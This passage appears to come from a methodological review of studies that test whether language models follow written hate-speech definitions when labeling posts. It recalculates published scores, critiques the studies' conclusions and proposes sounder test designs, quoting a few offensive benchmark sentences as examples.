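2. Does it do so because of race, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation, disability or gender?

A post is hateful under the narrow definition if both answers are yes. For the broad definition, only the first answer has to be yes, with "attack" in that question spelled out as insulting, threatening or abusing.

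To find posts on which these answers conflict with the model's default notion, the researcher then runs the model without a definition and keeps the posts that it labels differently. Some of those labels will be random and would change on a second run, so it's better to run the model several times and keep only the stable conflicts. Models have different defaults, so each model needs its own selection. The set needs both posts that are hateful under the definition and posts that aren't, so that a model can't pass by always giving the same answer. For over-inclusive models such as Bunovska's two, it may be hard to find posts that are hateful under the definition but not under the model's default notion. A very broad definition, like the one for the German newspaper comments, would supply more of them.

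Next, two people label the posts separately, using only the written definition and without seeing the model's answers. They should answer each question rather than just give a final label, so that a disagreement shows which words caused it. For example, given "Catholic estate agents are all parasites", one reader may answer yes to the second question because the post names a religion, while the other may answer no because it seems to be a complaint about a trade. The researcher can add a rule for such cases, but must then give the model the revised definition too. If the two readers still can't agree on a post, the researcher must remove it. CoPE's developers, who trained a model to apply written moderation policies, similarly require people to agree on how to apply a whole policy before anyone uses it.

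Two people who share an everyday notion of hate speech may also agree on a label that the definition doesn't support. Their answers to the separate questions make this easier to spot. Discarding unsettled posts limits the test to clear cases, though many real comments are unclear.

### How many posts a test needs

A random sample of posts is a poor test even if every label is correct. If the definition and the default notion disagree on 5% of posts, a sample of 1,000 contains only about 50 that help to tell them apart. Suppose the model's label matches the definition on 30 of those 50, an adherence of 60%. The 95% confidence interval is

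0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = 0.60 ± 0.14

The true figure could be from 46% to 74%, so the researcher can't tell whether the model follows the definition more than half the time. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way takes about 370 conflicting posts, and finding that many means labeling about 7,400 random ones.

Faulty labels are especially harmful here because they are likely to fall on the conflicting posts, where an annotator's own notion may differ from the definition too. Let *a* be the model's true adherence and *r* the share of conflicting posts with a wrong reference label. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the measured adherence is

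*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, and all 20 are among the 50 conflicting posts. Then 98% of the labels are still correct, but *r* is 0.4. On those 50 posts, a model that follows the definition perfectly would score 60%, and one that ignores it would score 40%.

Researchers should also expect to discard many posts. Weber and colleagues' three annotators were unanimous on only 155 of the 313 disputed comments, so a test built from real comments may need twice as many candidates as it will use. Researchers are likely to discard fewer posts if they write them for the test. Röttger and colleagues dropped fewer than 5% of theirs, but most of their posts come from 460 templates, with only the name of the group or the slur changed. A model that misclassifies one version of a template will probably misclassify most of the others, so a confidence interval that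 treats the versions as independent will be too narrow.

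## Comparing results with and without a definition

The simplest test is to have a model label the same posts with no definition in the prompt, a short definition and a detailed one, then compare the scores. If the model applies the definition, its labels should move closer to reference labels that follow it. In practice, adding a definition sometimes raises the scores and sometimes lowers them. Melis and colleagues note that Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for hate speech detection*, had already found such mixed results across datasets.

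### Short and long definitions

Korre and colleagues broke all 493 of their definitions into components to compare how much each one specifies. The components describe whom the speech targets, what it is meant to achieve and what form it takes. Three annotators marked a component as present only if the definition contained the word for that component or a word derived from it. "Harmful" therefore counts as "harm", but "hurt" does not, so two definitions with the same meaning can have different components.

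They then chose three definitions. The one from the Merriam-Webster dictionary is a single line, "Speech expressing hatred of a particular group of people". The Gab dataset's own definition is longer and covers attacks on a group's dignity through incitement to violence or hatred. The Macedonian Wikipedia definition is a long paragraph whose list of characteristics runs from race and religion to political views, occupation and hair color. The prompt told the model to rely only on the definition. There was no run without one, so the experiment compares short definitions with long ones. These are the F1 scores on the 500 Gab posts:

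| Model | Dictionary | Gab dataset | Macedonian Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

Korre and colleagues conclude that fuller definitions improve Llama 3's classification and worsen Mistral's. For Llama 3, only the Macedonian definition supports this. The published score for the Gab definition is 0.67, but the counts of right and wrong labels give 0.70, the same as for the dictionary definition. Mistral's scores differ by only 0.05, which could be partly chance, given 500 posts and no significance test.

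Refusals also affect the comparison because they were counted as "not hateful". Llama 3 refused to classify about 20 more posts with the dictionary definition than with the Macedonian one. If all of these were hateful posts that the model would otherwise have caught, its F1 with the dictionary definition would have been about 0.76, and most of the gap would have disappeared.

### Definitions built from parts

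Definitions taken from different sources differ in style as well as content. Melis and colleagues avoided this by writing one fixed phrase for each element and assembling definitions from the phrases. Their 14 elements fall into three groups:

| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| Basic elements | form of communication; target; problematic content; attributes that motivate the attack |
| More detail on the basic elements | fuller descriptions of the form, the target and the content; a list of attributes |
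| Additional information | effects on society; effects on individuals; exceptions; implicit hate; examples; references to laws |

The shortest definition describes content with "malevolent intentions toward a group or an individual", which covers any abuse. Adding that the attack is motivated by characteristics the group shares makes this a basic definition of hate speech. Melis and colleagues first tried fuller descriptions of the form, target and content, alone and in combination. They then took the best-scoring version for each model and dataset and added a list of attributes, with or without effects, exceptions and implicit hate. They left out examples and laws.

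The experiments tested the definitions on three datasets: HateCheck; *Learning from the Worst*, a collection of difficult posts that people helped to create; and real social media posts from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Each test used 3,901 posts, 68% of them hateful, and ran each prompt three times. The table gives the macro F1 scores.

| Model | Posts | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best of 17 assembled definitions |
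|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | HateCheck | 0.848 | 0.767 | 0.801 |
| | Learning from the Worst | 0.721 | 0.739 | 0.742 |
| | Measuring Hate Speech | 0.759 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| Mistral 7B | HateCheck | 0.786 | 0.751 | 0.817 |
| | Learning from the Worst | 0.561 | 0.538 | 0.622 |
| | Measuring Hate Speech | 0.791 | 0.771 | 0.782 |
| Flan-T5-XL | HateCheck | 0.722 | 0.760 | 0.763 |
| | Learning from the Worst | 0.610 | 0.624 | 0.642 |
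| | Measuring Hate Speech | 0.742 | 0.748 | 0.755 |

Adding the dataset's own definition to the prompt lowered the score in five of the nine comparisons. Flan-T5's score rose on all three datasets, and Mistral's fell on all three. Llama 3's largest change was a drop of 0.081 on HateCheck. Its high score there without a definition may mean that it had seen the posts in training. The last column makes the assembled definitions look better than they are, because it shows the best of 17 attempts on the same posts.

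The Llama 3 and Mistral models are the same versions that Korre and colleagues used, but the trends differ. Among the definitions from the first step, Mistral's HateCheck score fell as the definition got longer (correlation −0.96). Yet its best scores on HateCheck and *Learning from the Worst* came from even longer definitions that listed attributes, described effects and mentioned implicit hate. Length alone therefore doesn't explain Mistral's results, and it made almost no difference to Llama 3's results on HateCheck.

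### When the score does not change

If accuracy stays the same when a definition is added, the model may have ignored the definition, or its default notion may already have agreed with the definition. Even a model that switches completely from its default notion to the definition gains little accuracy if the two rarely conflict. In the earlier example, they conflicted on 5% of posts and the gain was 3.5 percentage points. A gain of three points could therefore mean nearly complete adherence on one dataset and almost none on another.

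There is little room for a gain of this kind on HateCheck. *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection* (Bateni, 2026), a third bachelor's thesis from Delft, gave three small models either no definition, HateCheck's own definition or that definition rewritten as a set of criteria. Without demonstrations, HateCheck's definition raised the macro F1 of Gemma 2 from 0.750 to 0.825, left Qwen2.5 at 0.831 and moved Llama 3.2 from 0.802 to 0.800. The rewritten version did no better for any of the three.

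HateCheck's definition conflicts most clearly with a broader notion of hate speech on posts that abuse individuals or unprotected groups. These posts make up only 3.4% of the total, so a model could change its label on all of them with little effect on its overall score.

Bateni also reports accuracy on these posts, averaged over all 36 combinations of model, definition and demonstrations. The models correctly labeled 22.8% of the abuse against individuals and 33.6% of the attacks on unprotected groups as non-hateful. Only 24 of the 36 runs had a definition in the prompt. Their averages would be highest if the other 12 runs got every one of these posts wrong, and even then they would be only 34% and 50%. So with a definition that excluded abuse of individuals, the models still labeled most of it hateful, and the flat scores of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 are not good evidence that their own notion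 of hate speech matched the definition.

When Bateni added eight demonstrations, the definition no longer helped any model and often lowered the score slightly. All three models scored highest without a definition when the demonstrations were chosen for their similarity to the post being classified, and Llama 3.2 reached 0.943. But HateCheck's posts come from templates, so a demonstration can be nearly identical to that post. For "I hate women", the closest hateful demonstration is "I despise women".

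Accuracy can also stay steady while the errors change considerably. *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* (Dragomir, 2026), another Delft bachelor's thesis, tested seven definitions on HateCheck. Llama 3's accuracy stayed between 84% and 86%. With a definition based on Reddit's policy, it made 368 false alarms and missed 143 hateful posts. With one based on Croatian law, it made 544 false alarms and missed 53 hateful posts.

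Dragomir scored all seven definitions against HateCheck's original labels, so some of these errors may be correct applications of a definition that differs from HateCheck's. Qwen2.5 7B missed 469 hateful posts with the Croatian definition and only 89 with the Reddit one. The Croatian law covers inciting violence or hatred, so a strict reader might decide that some insults fall outside it. But Llama 3 became more likely to label posts hateful when given the same definition, so the two models can't both have been applying the law correctly.

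The lack of labels for each definition also weakens Korre and colleagues' argument that models rely more on their internal knowledge than on the definition alone. They base this argument on the models' biases persisting when the definition changes. Llama 3 labeled only 54 of the 500 posts differently under the Gab and Macedonian definitions. In the published counts, 51 of these were "not hateful" under the Gab definition and "hateful" under the Macedonian one, and three were the reverse.

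The Macedonian definition is the only one of the three that lists political views, and many of the hateful posts that Llama 3 caught only with that definition were about liberals, communists or undocumented migrants. This is roughly the effect a broader definition should have. Korre and colleagues point out that the model still labeled "Real friends don't let their friends get infected with communism" as not hateful, but that post attacks an ideology, while the definition covers attacks on people.

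Nobody worked out how many of the 500 labels should have changed. If the two definitions conflict on 60 posts, the 54 changes could mean that the model followed the definitions almost fully, but if they conflict on 200, most of the labels that should have changed didn't. The experiment also had no run without a definition, so it didn't measure the internal knowledge that Korre and colleagues appeal to. Their explanation may be right, but these results don't establish it.

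### When the score rises

Bunovska avoided the problem of missing labels by relabeling the test sentences for each definition. Adding the matching definition to the prompt raised F1 by at most 0.048, for Flan-T5-XL with Reddit's policy. Adding Meta's policy slightly lowered Qwen2.5-3B's score.

Flan-T5-XL's default notion of hate speech was so much broader than Bulgarian law that nearly half of its labels should have changed when the prompt included the law. But adding the law raised its F1 only from 0.52 to 0.56, and reduced the share of legally permitted sentences it flagged only from 66% to 54%.

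Even this small improvement may have little to do with what the law says. The table, calculated from Bunovska's scores, gives the share of sentences that each model flagged with each definition:

| Definition in the prompt | Share it makes hateful | Flagged by Flan-T5-XL | Flagged by Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 75% | 87% |
| Croatian law | 63% | 67% | 82% |
| Meta's policy | 63% | 69% | 88% |
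| Reddit's policy | 50% | 67% | 84% |
| Bulgarian law | 28% | 65% | 83% |

More than twice as many sentences count as hate speech under Croatian law as under Bulgarian law, yet each model flagged nearly the same share under both. Flan-T5-XL flagged fewer sentences when given any of these definitions, which improved its score because it had been flagging too many. The models could still have flagged different sentences under each definition. Bunovska found that Flan-T5-XL corrected relatively many labels on sentences about gender when the definition excluded gender, which suggests that it used some of the definition's content. Qwen showed no such pattern.

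Other results also suggest that a definition can change a model's labels for reasons unrelated to what the definition says. Korre and colleagues gave Llama 3 an extract from Syrian criminal law. One sentence prohibits stirring up "sectarian or racial strife", and nearly all the rest is about prison terms, fines and lost civil rights. Llama 3 had an F1 of 0.74 with this text, higher than with the Gab dataset's own definition.

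With a one-sentence definition from a dataset of Levantine Arabic tweets, the model's F1 was only 0.32, which means it missed most of the hateful posts. That definition covers anything that "disparages" people for their race, gender, religion, sexual orientation or other characteristics, so far more posts should count as hateful under it than under the Syrian law. The low score is unexplained, though refusals may have contributed.

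Dragomir's results for posts that quote hate speech to condemn it are similarly odd. Two of the seven definitions explicitly allow such posts. Llama 3 labeled 22% of them correctly with one of these definitions and 16% with the other, which was based on Meta's policy. It did best, with 34%, using the Reddit definition, which doesn't mention quotation or condemnation. Adding a rule for these posts may have helped a little, since Llama 3 labeled only 3% correctly with a very basic definition, but something else about the Reddit definition helped more.

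Melis and colleagues grouped HateCheck's posts into types to look for effects of individual elements of the definition. One element is an exception for attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions. When the definition included this exception and the list of attributes, Mistral's error rate on non-hateful posts that resemble hate speech was 23%, down from 35% with no definition. These posts include abuse of individuals, so the exception seems to explain the improvement.

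The same definition also raised Mistral's error rate on misspelled hate speech from 21% to 29%. The exception has nothing to do with spelling, so Mistral seems to have become less likely to label any post hateful. When the definition mentioned implicit hate, Mistral missed 16% of implicit and indirectly phrased hate, compared with 19% without a definition, and its errors on the other two types also fell.

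The wording of a definition can affect results even when its content stays the same. According to Melis and colleagues, the Measuring Hate Speech corpus's definition contains exactly the same elements as their basic definition of hate speech. But Llama 3 scored 0.742 with the corpus's definition and 0.707 with the basic one. This 0.035 difference is larger than many of the gains that studies attribute to adding a definition.

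### How stable the labels are

A definition could also affect how consistent a model's labels are without changing the average score. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explicit Hate Speech Definitions* (Santos, 2026), also written for a bachelor's degree at Delft, Llama 3 8B labelled HateCheck posts less consistently when the prompt included Reddit's policy or Bulgarian law. Santos ran the model once for each prompt and used the probabilities of the two labels to draw 50 simulated labels for each post. Two draws for the same post agreed 95.8% of the time without a definition, 95.2% with Reddit's policy and 93.4% with Bulgarian law.

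Melis and colleagues found the opposite with the same model and test posts. They ran each prompt three times with some randomness in the output, and Llama 3 answered consistently on 91% of the posts without a definition and on 92% to 95% with one. The experiments differ in several ways, including the prompts and Santos's use of a compressed version of the model, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

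The choice of definitions may partly explain this. Melis and colleagues' definitions mostly agree with a common notion of hate speech, while Bulgarian law is narrower and, for instance, omits gender. Santos suggests that the law conflicts with the model's own idea of hate speech and makes the model less certain. If so, the definition did affect the model, even where the most likely label stayed the same.

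Santos also found that the probabilities fitted the reference labels less well with either definition than without one. The thesis used HateCheck's original labels, which count attacks on women as hateful, so Llama 3 would have scored worse if it had started to apply Bulgarian law to those posts.

### Adding control texts

Replacing the definition with an irrelevant text of equal length can show whether a gain in accuracy comes from the definition's content. The replacement might define a navigable waterway, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, including the instruction to label hate speech. Suppose a model's accuracy is 78% with no definition, 81% with the waterway text and 83% with the real definition. The extra text alone would then account for three of the five points gained, leaving at most two for the definition's content.

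Using irrelevant text as a control can mislead if the text confuses the model. If the text is about waterways, for example, the model may look for waterways in the posts and label nearly all of them "not hateful", which would make the real definition look more useful than it is. A text about hate speech that doesn't specify which posts count avoids this. It could say that hate speech is a serious problem online and ask for careful labeling. If that text raises the score as much as the definition does, the definition probably helped by making the task clearer or more emphatic.

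Testing several paraphrases of the real definition would show how much the score varies with wording alone, and running one prompt repeatedly would show how much it varies by chance. None of the experiments discussed here, by Korre and colleagues, Melis and colleagues or the four Delft students, included an irrelevant text. The extract from Syrian law comes closest, but it mentions racial strife.

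Even with control texts, label changes can cancel out in the overall score. With Croatian law in the prompt, Bunovska's Qwen model changed 247 of its 3,634 labels. About 175 changed from wrong to right and 72 from right to wrong, and its F1 rose by only 0.014.

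## Counting the decisions that a right or a wrong definition changes

Casanova and colleagues, who proposed the DSF score, also counted changed labels, on a much larger scale than Bunovska did. They used the same nine models and five of the six datasets (Twitter hate speech, OLID, GameTox, Fox News comments and Jigsaw), again with 1,000 posts from each. Each model labeled the posts with a zero-shot prompt, then again with the dataset's own definition, with definitions from other datasets, and with demonstrations. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, so newer ones may respond differently.

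### Corrections and new errors

Four figures describe how the labels under a new prompt differ from the zero-shot labels. "Positive" here means toxic, hateful or offensive, depending on the dataset.

- Change rate = posts whose label changes / all posts
- Rescue rate = zero-shot errors that become correct / all zero-shot errors
- Corruption rate = correct zero-shot labels that become wrong / all correct zero-shot labels
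- Prediction bias = share of posts the model labels positive − share the annotators labeled positive

Since there are only two labels, every change either corrects an error or creates one. If *c* is the change rate and *g* the gain in accuracy, then

share of posts corrected = (*c* + *g*) / 2

share of posts newly wrong = (*c* − *g*) / 2

With the right definition in the prompt, average accuracy across nine models rose from 80.3% to 82.0%, a gain of 1.7 points. (The paper's text gives 2.2 points, which fits the six models in its regression analyses.) The change rate across the nine models was 11.3%. Out of 1,000 posts, the definition therefore changed 113 labels for a net gain of 17 correct ones, which means about 65 corrections and 48 new errors. It corrected about 33% of the 197 zero-shot errors (the rescue rate) and made about 6% of the 803 correct labels wrong.

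If the new prompt had changed 11.3% of the labels regardless of whether they were correct, it would have corrected 22 errors and created 91. It corrected 65, so the changes were not random. But the definition may not explain all of the improvement over chance. Models make more of their mistakes on posts they are unsure about, and any rewording of the prompt could flip those labels. The study had no control text, so it is unclear how many of the 65 corrections came from rewording alone.

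When Mistral-Small-24B used the Twitter dataset's definition on other datasets, it corrected 73.7% of its zero-shot errors (the rescue rate) and mislabeled 21.0% of the posts it had classified correctly (the corruption rate). Its zero-shot accuracy was 78.0%, so in 1,000 posts it would correct about 162 errors and make about 164 new ones. Nearly a third of its labels would change, but its accuracy would barely move.

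### Errors that survive a new prompt

Casanova and colleagues report a rescue rate of 34.8% over all the prompts they tried. They write that nearly two-thirds of errors resist correction "through any prompting strategy", and call this decision stickiness.

The published error counts indicate which prompts went into the figure. Each model's count is a multiple of eight, and the eight prompts that fit are one with the right definition, one with four demonstrations, one with both, and five with wrong definitions. A caption in the paper's appendix confirms that the calculation includes wrong definitions. More than half of the attempts to correct an error therefore used a definition written for another dataset.

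The figure is also an average over attempts. An error that two of the eight prompts corrected counts as 25% rescued, so the share of errors that no prompt corrected is almost certainly well below two-thirds. The 33% calculated above is a better measure of what the right definition does, and it happens to be nearly the same.

| Model | Parameters | Zero-shot accuracy | Accuracy with the right definition | Rescue rate over eight prompts |
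|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 24 billion | 78.0% | 81.0% | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 81.3% | 83.0% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 76.7% | 80.1% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | undisclosed | 81.6% | 83.3% | 35.7% |
| Mixtral | 47 billion | 81.0% | 82.7% | 34.6% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 80.5% | 81.3% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 79.8% | 82.1% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 80.5% | 82.3% | 30.4% |
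| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 83.3% | 82.2% | 27.8% |

Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to correct. Qwen2.5 had the lowest rescue rate and was the only model whose accuracy fell when the prompt included the right definition. It also had the highest zero-shot accuracy, so its remaining errors may have been on harder examples.

A model with a low rescue rate can still be sensitive to the definition in the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B had one of the lowest rescue rates, but its accuracy depended the most on the definition among the six models in the regression analyses. It scored 82.1% with the right definition and 73.0% with the worst of the wrong ones.

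The models also had to rate their confidence in each label from 0 to 100. When a model had been wrong with a confidence between 60 and 70, a new prompt corrected the label 51.8% of the time. Above 90, the correction rate fell to 20.8%. The rate was also low for the few errors with very low confidence, but many of those posts were single words from game chat, such as "noob" or "bot", which nobody could judge without the rest of the conversation.

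Casanova and colleagues infer from the persistence of confident errors that the model's own notion of the category is hard to override. But some of these errors may be correct answers scored against faulty labels, and the right definition should not change those answers. To check for this, they repeated the analysis on a second Jigsaw dataset, whose creators had tried to reduce bias in how annotators label posts that mention identity groups. The rescue rates there ranged from 24.9% to 38.2%. This makes that bias an unlikely explanation, but annotators can depart from a definition in many other ways.

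Some errors have nothing to do with definitions. A model that doesn't recognize a coded slur will label the post harmless whichever definition of hate speech it uses. A definition should correct an error only where the model understood the post and its default notion led to the wrong label. The rescue rate combines both kinds of error, so it isn't a measure of definition adherence. The 51.8% rate for moderately confident errors is also only slightly above the 50% that random guessing would correct.

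Demonstrations left many errors in place on other subjects too. On two datasets about irony and subjectivity, they rescued 45.0% of the zero-shot errors.

#### Three attempts in a row

Casanova and colleagues also tried to correct errors step by step. They took 100 zero-shot errors for each combination of six models and five datasets. They first showed the model a few labeled examples, then added the right definition, and finally asked it to reconsider. The examples corrected 7.5% of the errors. The total rose to 16.3% with the definition and 18.7% after the request to reconsider. For errors with a confidence above 90, the total reached only 8.5%.

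These rates are lower than the 34.8% for single prompts, even though the model had more information by the end. The likely reason is that each prompt also showed the model its previous answers and confidence scores. Language models tend to continue a text consistently, so a model that sees its earlier "not toxic" may well repeat it. Mistral-Small was the easiest model to correct with a fresh prompt but among the hardest to correct here, at 12.9%. The test shows that arguing with a model about a label works poorly, but it is weaker evidence about whether the model's notion of toxicity can resist a definition. A better definition is more likely to change the label in a new conversation.

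### Borrowing a definition from another dataset

To test the effect of a wrong definition, Casanova and colleagues took the five datasets' definitions and a sixth from CONDA, another collection of game chat, and grouped them by scope. The two narrow definitions, from the Twitter and Fox News datasets, cover only identity-based attacks. The two medium ones, from GameTox and OLID, also cover insults, threats and offensive language that target no particular group. The two broad ones are Jigsaw's single sentence about rude comments and CONDA's definition, which includes sarcasm and veiled insults.

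They applied each definition to the datasets it did not come from. The results are averages over nine models.

| Definition in the prompt | Scope | Change rate | Shift in positive labels (points) | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | varies | 11.3% | reference | 82.0% | 88.1% |
| Twitter hate speech | narrow | 23.1% | −12.1 | 78.5% | 88.1% |
| Fox News hate speech | narrow | 17.5% | −7.2 | 82.6% | 90.6% |
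| GameTox | medium | 15.4% | +0.5 | 79.6% | 86.5% |
| OLID | medium | 10.9% | +5.1 | 81.9% | 89.1% |
| Jigsaw | broad | 9.2% | +8.8 | 81.1% | 85.0% |
| CONDA | broad | 13.3% | +13.1 | 76.4% | 88.5% |

The fourth column is the prediction bias. Casanova and colleagues give no number for the right definition and call it the reference, so they probably measured the shifts from that definition rather than from the annotators' rate.

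The models flagged fewer posts with narrow definitions and more with broad ones, which would not happen if they ignored the definition. Of the two narrow definitions, Twitter's led them to flag fewer posts and change more labels than Fox News's did. This may be because only the Twitter definition has a note that profanity and insults are not hate speech unless they target an identity group, but the two definitions also differ in other ways.

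The models' stated confidence does not indicate whether a definition is wrong. It averaged 87.0% with no definition and stayed between 85% and 91% with every definition, right or wrong. With the CONDA definition, the models were 88.5% confident and 76.4% accurate. Confidence was highest with the Fox News definition, one of the narrow ones.

Casanova and colleagues call this a critical calibration failure, but they note that the model cannot determine which definition the user meant to give. A moderator with the wrong rulebook could likewise apply it correctly and be quite sure of each decision. Users therefore can't find a mistaken definition by looking for low-confidence labels. They need a sample of posts that people have labeled by the intended definition.

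### When the wrong definition scores higher

The Fox News definition scored 82.6% on datasets it wasn't written for, slightly more than the 82.0% for the right definitions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first leaves out the Fox News comments, which are among the harder posts, and the second includes them.

The accuracy figures for each dataset, which cover six of the models, allow a rough correction. On the four datasets other than Fox News, accuracy was 81.5% zero-shot and about 82% with the Fox News definition. If the Fox News comments scored no more than roughly 80% with their own definition, the right definitions did better than the Fox News definition on the other four datasets. But the comments could have scored higher, since they went from 72% without a definition to 78.4% with the Twitter definition. The published figures therefore don't show whether the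 wrong definition was better.

The same breakdown shows where each wrong definition helped and where it did harm:

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Twitter def. | Fox News def. | GameTox def. | OLID def. | Jigsaw def. | CONDA def. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter hate speech | 90.1% | own | 88.7% | 89.1% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 80.8% |
| Fox News comments | 72.3% | 78.4% | own | 75.6% | 73.8% | 70.6% | 61.6% |
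| GameTox | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.2% | own | 90.9% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| OLID | 75.1% | 74.3% | 75.8% | 79.7% | own | 79.9% | 79.7% |
| Jigsaw | 70.5% | 73.0% | 75.5% | 75.8% | 77.4% | own | 70.4% |

On the two hate speech datasets (at the top), the broad CONDA definition lowered accuracy by about 10 points. On GameTox, where ordinary insults count as toxic, it did not lower accuracy, but the narrow Twitter definition lowered it by 5 points. A definition from a similar dataset can be nearly as good as the right one, or at least better than none. The Twitter and Fox News definitions both cover attacks on people for their race, gender or sexual orientation, so most of the Fox News comments should get the same label under either definition.

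Such overlap explains much of why accuracy stays high with a "wrong" definition. Casanova and colleagues suggest two other reasons. The model's default notion may limit how much any definition can change its labels, or the annotators' labels may fit another definition better than the dataset's own. The second could be true of Jigsaw, where both narrow definitions improved accuracy, although a definition limited to identity attacks should make a model miss many rude comments. Either the models had been flagging far too many comments, or the annotators had a narrower idea of toxicity than Jigsaw's one-sentence definition implies.

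Casanova and colleagues conclude that the choice of definition matters more than the choice of model, reporting a variation of 17 points across definitions and 5 across models. The 17-point variation appears only on the Fox News comments. On the other four datasets, the best and worst wrong definitions were 6 to 8 points apart, which is closer to the 6.6-point gap between the best and worst models when no definition was given.

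### How far the labels should have moved

Cases in which the borrowed definition clearly conflicts with the dataset's labels can help show whether the models' default notion kept them from applying the definition they were given. OLID's definition counts any post with swear words as offensive. In the original Twitter dataset, annotators labeled only 5.8% of the tweets as hate speech and most of the others as offensive language. If the 1,000 sampled tweets had a similar mix, a model that applied OLID's definition should have flagged most of them, and its accuracy on the hate speech labels would have been far below 50%.

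Accuracy was 84.4% with the definition and 90.1% without it, so the models moved in the direction the definition required. But they flagged at most about 21% of the tweets, far fewer than it required. That figure assumes that they caught all the hate speech (5.8% of tweets) and that every mistake (15.6%) was a false alarm.

The same thing happens in reverse with the Twitter definition on GameTox. About 42.5% of GameTox messages are toxic, and presumably most of these insult another player without referring to identity, which the Twitter definition excludes. The models were 85.0% accurate, so in every 100 messages they missed at most 15 toxic ones and flagged at least 27 of the 42 or so. They evidently still flagged many ordinary insults despite the definition.

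The label name may explain part of this. The prompts apparently kept the dataset's own label name when the definition changed, so a model could read a definition headed "Offensive" and then have to answer "hateful" or "not hateful". A model that considers a tweet offensive but not hateful might reasonably answer "not hateful". It would then be treating the definition as one for a different category, not ignoring it.

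Casanova and colleagues write that models faithfully follow wrong definitions, and also that most errors remain when the definition is right. Both can be true because a definition can shift the share of positive labels while leaving most labels unchanged. A shift of 12 points takes a net change of only 120 labels in 1,000, and even the Twitter definition, which changed the most labels, left 77% of them as they were. Keeping the same label is correct for many posts, such as a remark about a bus timetable, which no definition makes hateful. For others, such as the swearing in the Twitter dataset, it is a failure to apply the definition.

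#### A different threshold or a different rule

A model could produce the same shift without using the details of a definition. It might give each post a rough score for nastiness and flag everything above a threshold. A narrow definition might then raise the threshold and a broad one lower it, without changing the order of the posts. Only posts near the threshold would change labels, which would also explain why confident errors are so hard to correct.

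Two posts from the four-post example distinguish these possibilities. Neither is hateful under the narrow definition, but "You are hopeless at this game" is mild and "Every estate agent in this town is a parasite" is much harsher. A model that applied the definition would stop flagging both, whereas one that only became stricter about what it flags would stop flagging the first but probably still flag the second.

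The study didn't compare posts in this way, but it reports the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive post above a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Averaged over nine models, it was 0.868 without a definition and 0.864 with the right one. The right definition therefore improved accuracy without improving how the models ranked the posts, which is the effect a change of threshold would have.

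The six models' AUC was 0.790 with the Twitter definition, compared with about 0.864 without a definition. The definition seems to have changed how the models ranked some posts, perhaps by moving insults without an identity target down the order. The 0.790 figure excludes the Twitter dataset, one of the easiest, so part of the difference may come from leaving out those posts.

### Laws as definitions

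Laws are a demanding test because they often leave out groups or kinds of abuse that most people would call hateful, and they add conditions, such as incitement, that ordinary readers don't think about. Bunovska's thesis gives the most direct count because its reference labels follow each law or policy. When a model's default label is wrong in that thesis, the model and the definition disagree about the sentence, though some of these errors are misreadings. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracy and change rates for the 3,634 test sentences.

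| Definition added | Flan-T5-XL: errors before | Corrected | Newly wrong | Qwen2.5-3B: errors before | Corrected | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian law | 723 | 203 (28%) | 93 | 912 | 175 (19%) | 72 |
| Meta's policy | 723 | 164 (23%) | 92 | 912 | 73 (8%) | 120 |
| Reddit's policy | 1,057 | 296 (28%) | 29 | 1,358 | 185 (14%) | 77 |
| Bulgarian law | 1,774 | 327 (18%) | 31 | 2,153 | 163 (8%) | 30 |

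Most changes were in the right direction, as Bunovska emphasizes, up to 91% of them for Flan-T5-XL with Bulgarian law. But 82% of that model's errors remained. The 91% is also less remarkable because dropping the model's flags at random would have been right about 64% of the time, since by default it flagged so many sentences that Bulgarian law permits.

The thesis concludes that laws and platform policies guide models better than definitions built from an academic framework, but the difference is less clear when measured by rescue rate. The two framework definitions corrected 17% and 19% of Flan-T5-XL's errors, about the same as Bulgarian law. They corrected around 6% of Qwen's errors, less than the other definitions did.

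One test sentence shows why a correct change is weak evidence that a model used the law in the prompt. Flan-T5-XL flagged "I'm going to stab a woman tomorrow" by default. With Bulgarian law in the prompt, it correctly stopped flagging the sentence, because that law doesn't cover gender. But it also stopped with Croatian law, which lists gender. Having any criminal statute in the prompt seems to have made the model less likely to flag this sentence, whatever groups the statute protected. This is one of ten cases that Bunovska printed, all of which she chose because at least one definition had corrected the classification.

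Both models are small, with about 3 billion parameters. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested a larger one, Llama 3 70B, along with Qwen2 7B. Three people with training in law or criminology judged whether each of 100 hateful tweets about women and immigrants was prosecutable in Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom. The models had to predict how many of the three said yes, with or without the full text of the law in the prompt.

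The score is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's answer and the experts' count, so lower is better. The last column, calculated from the published label counts, gives the score of a program that always answers "not prosecutable".

| Law | Qwen2 7B, without / with the law | Llama 3 70B, without / with the law | Always "not prosecutable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 1.26 / 1.24 | 1.58 / 1.74 | 0.76 |
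| Italy | 1.33 / 1.07 | 1.84 / 1.94 | 0.76 |
| United Kingdom | 1.31 / 1.51 | 1.72 / 1.42 | 0.68 |

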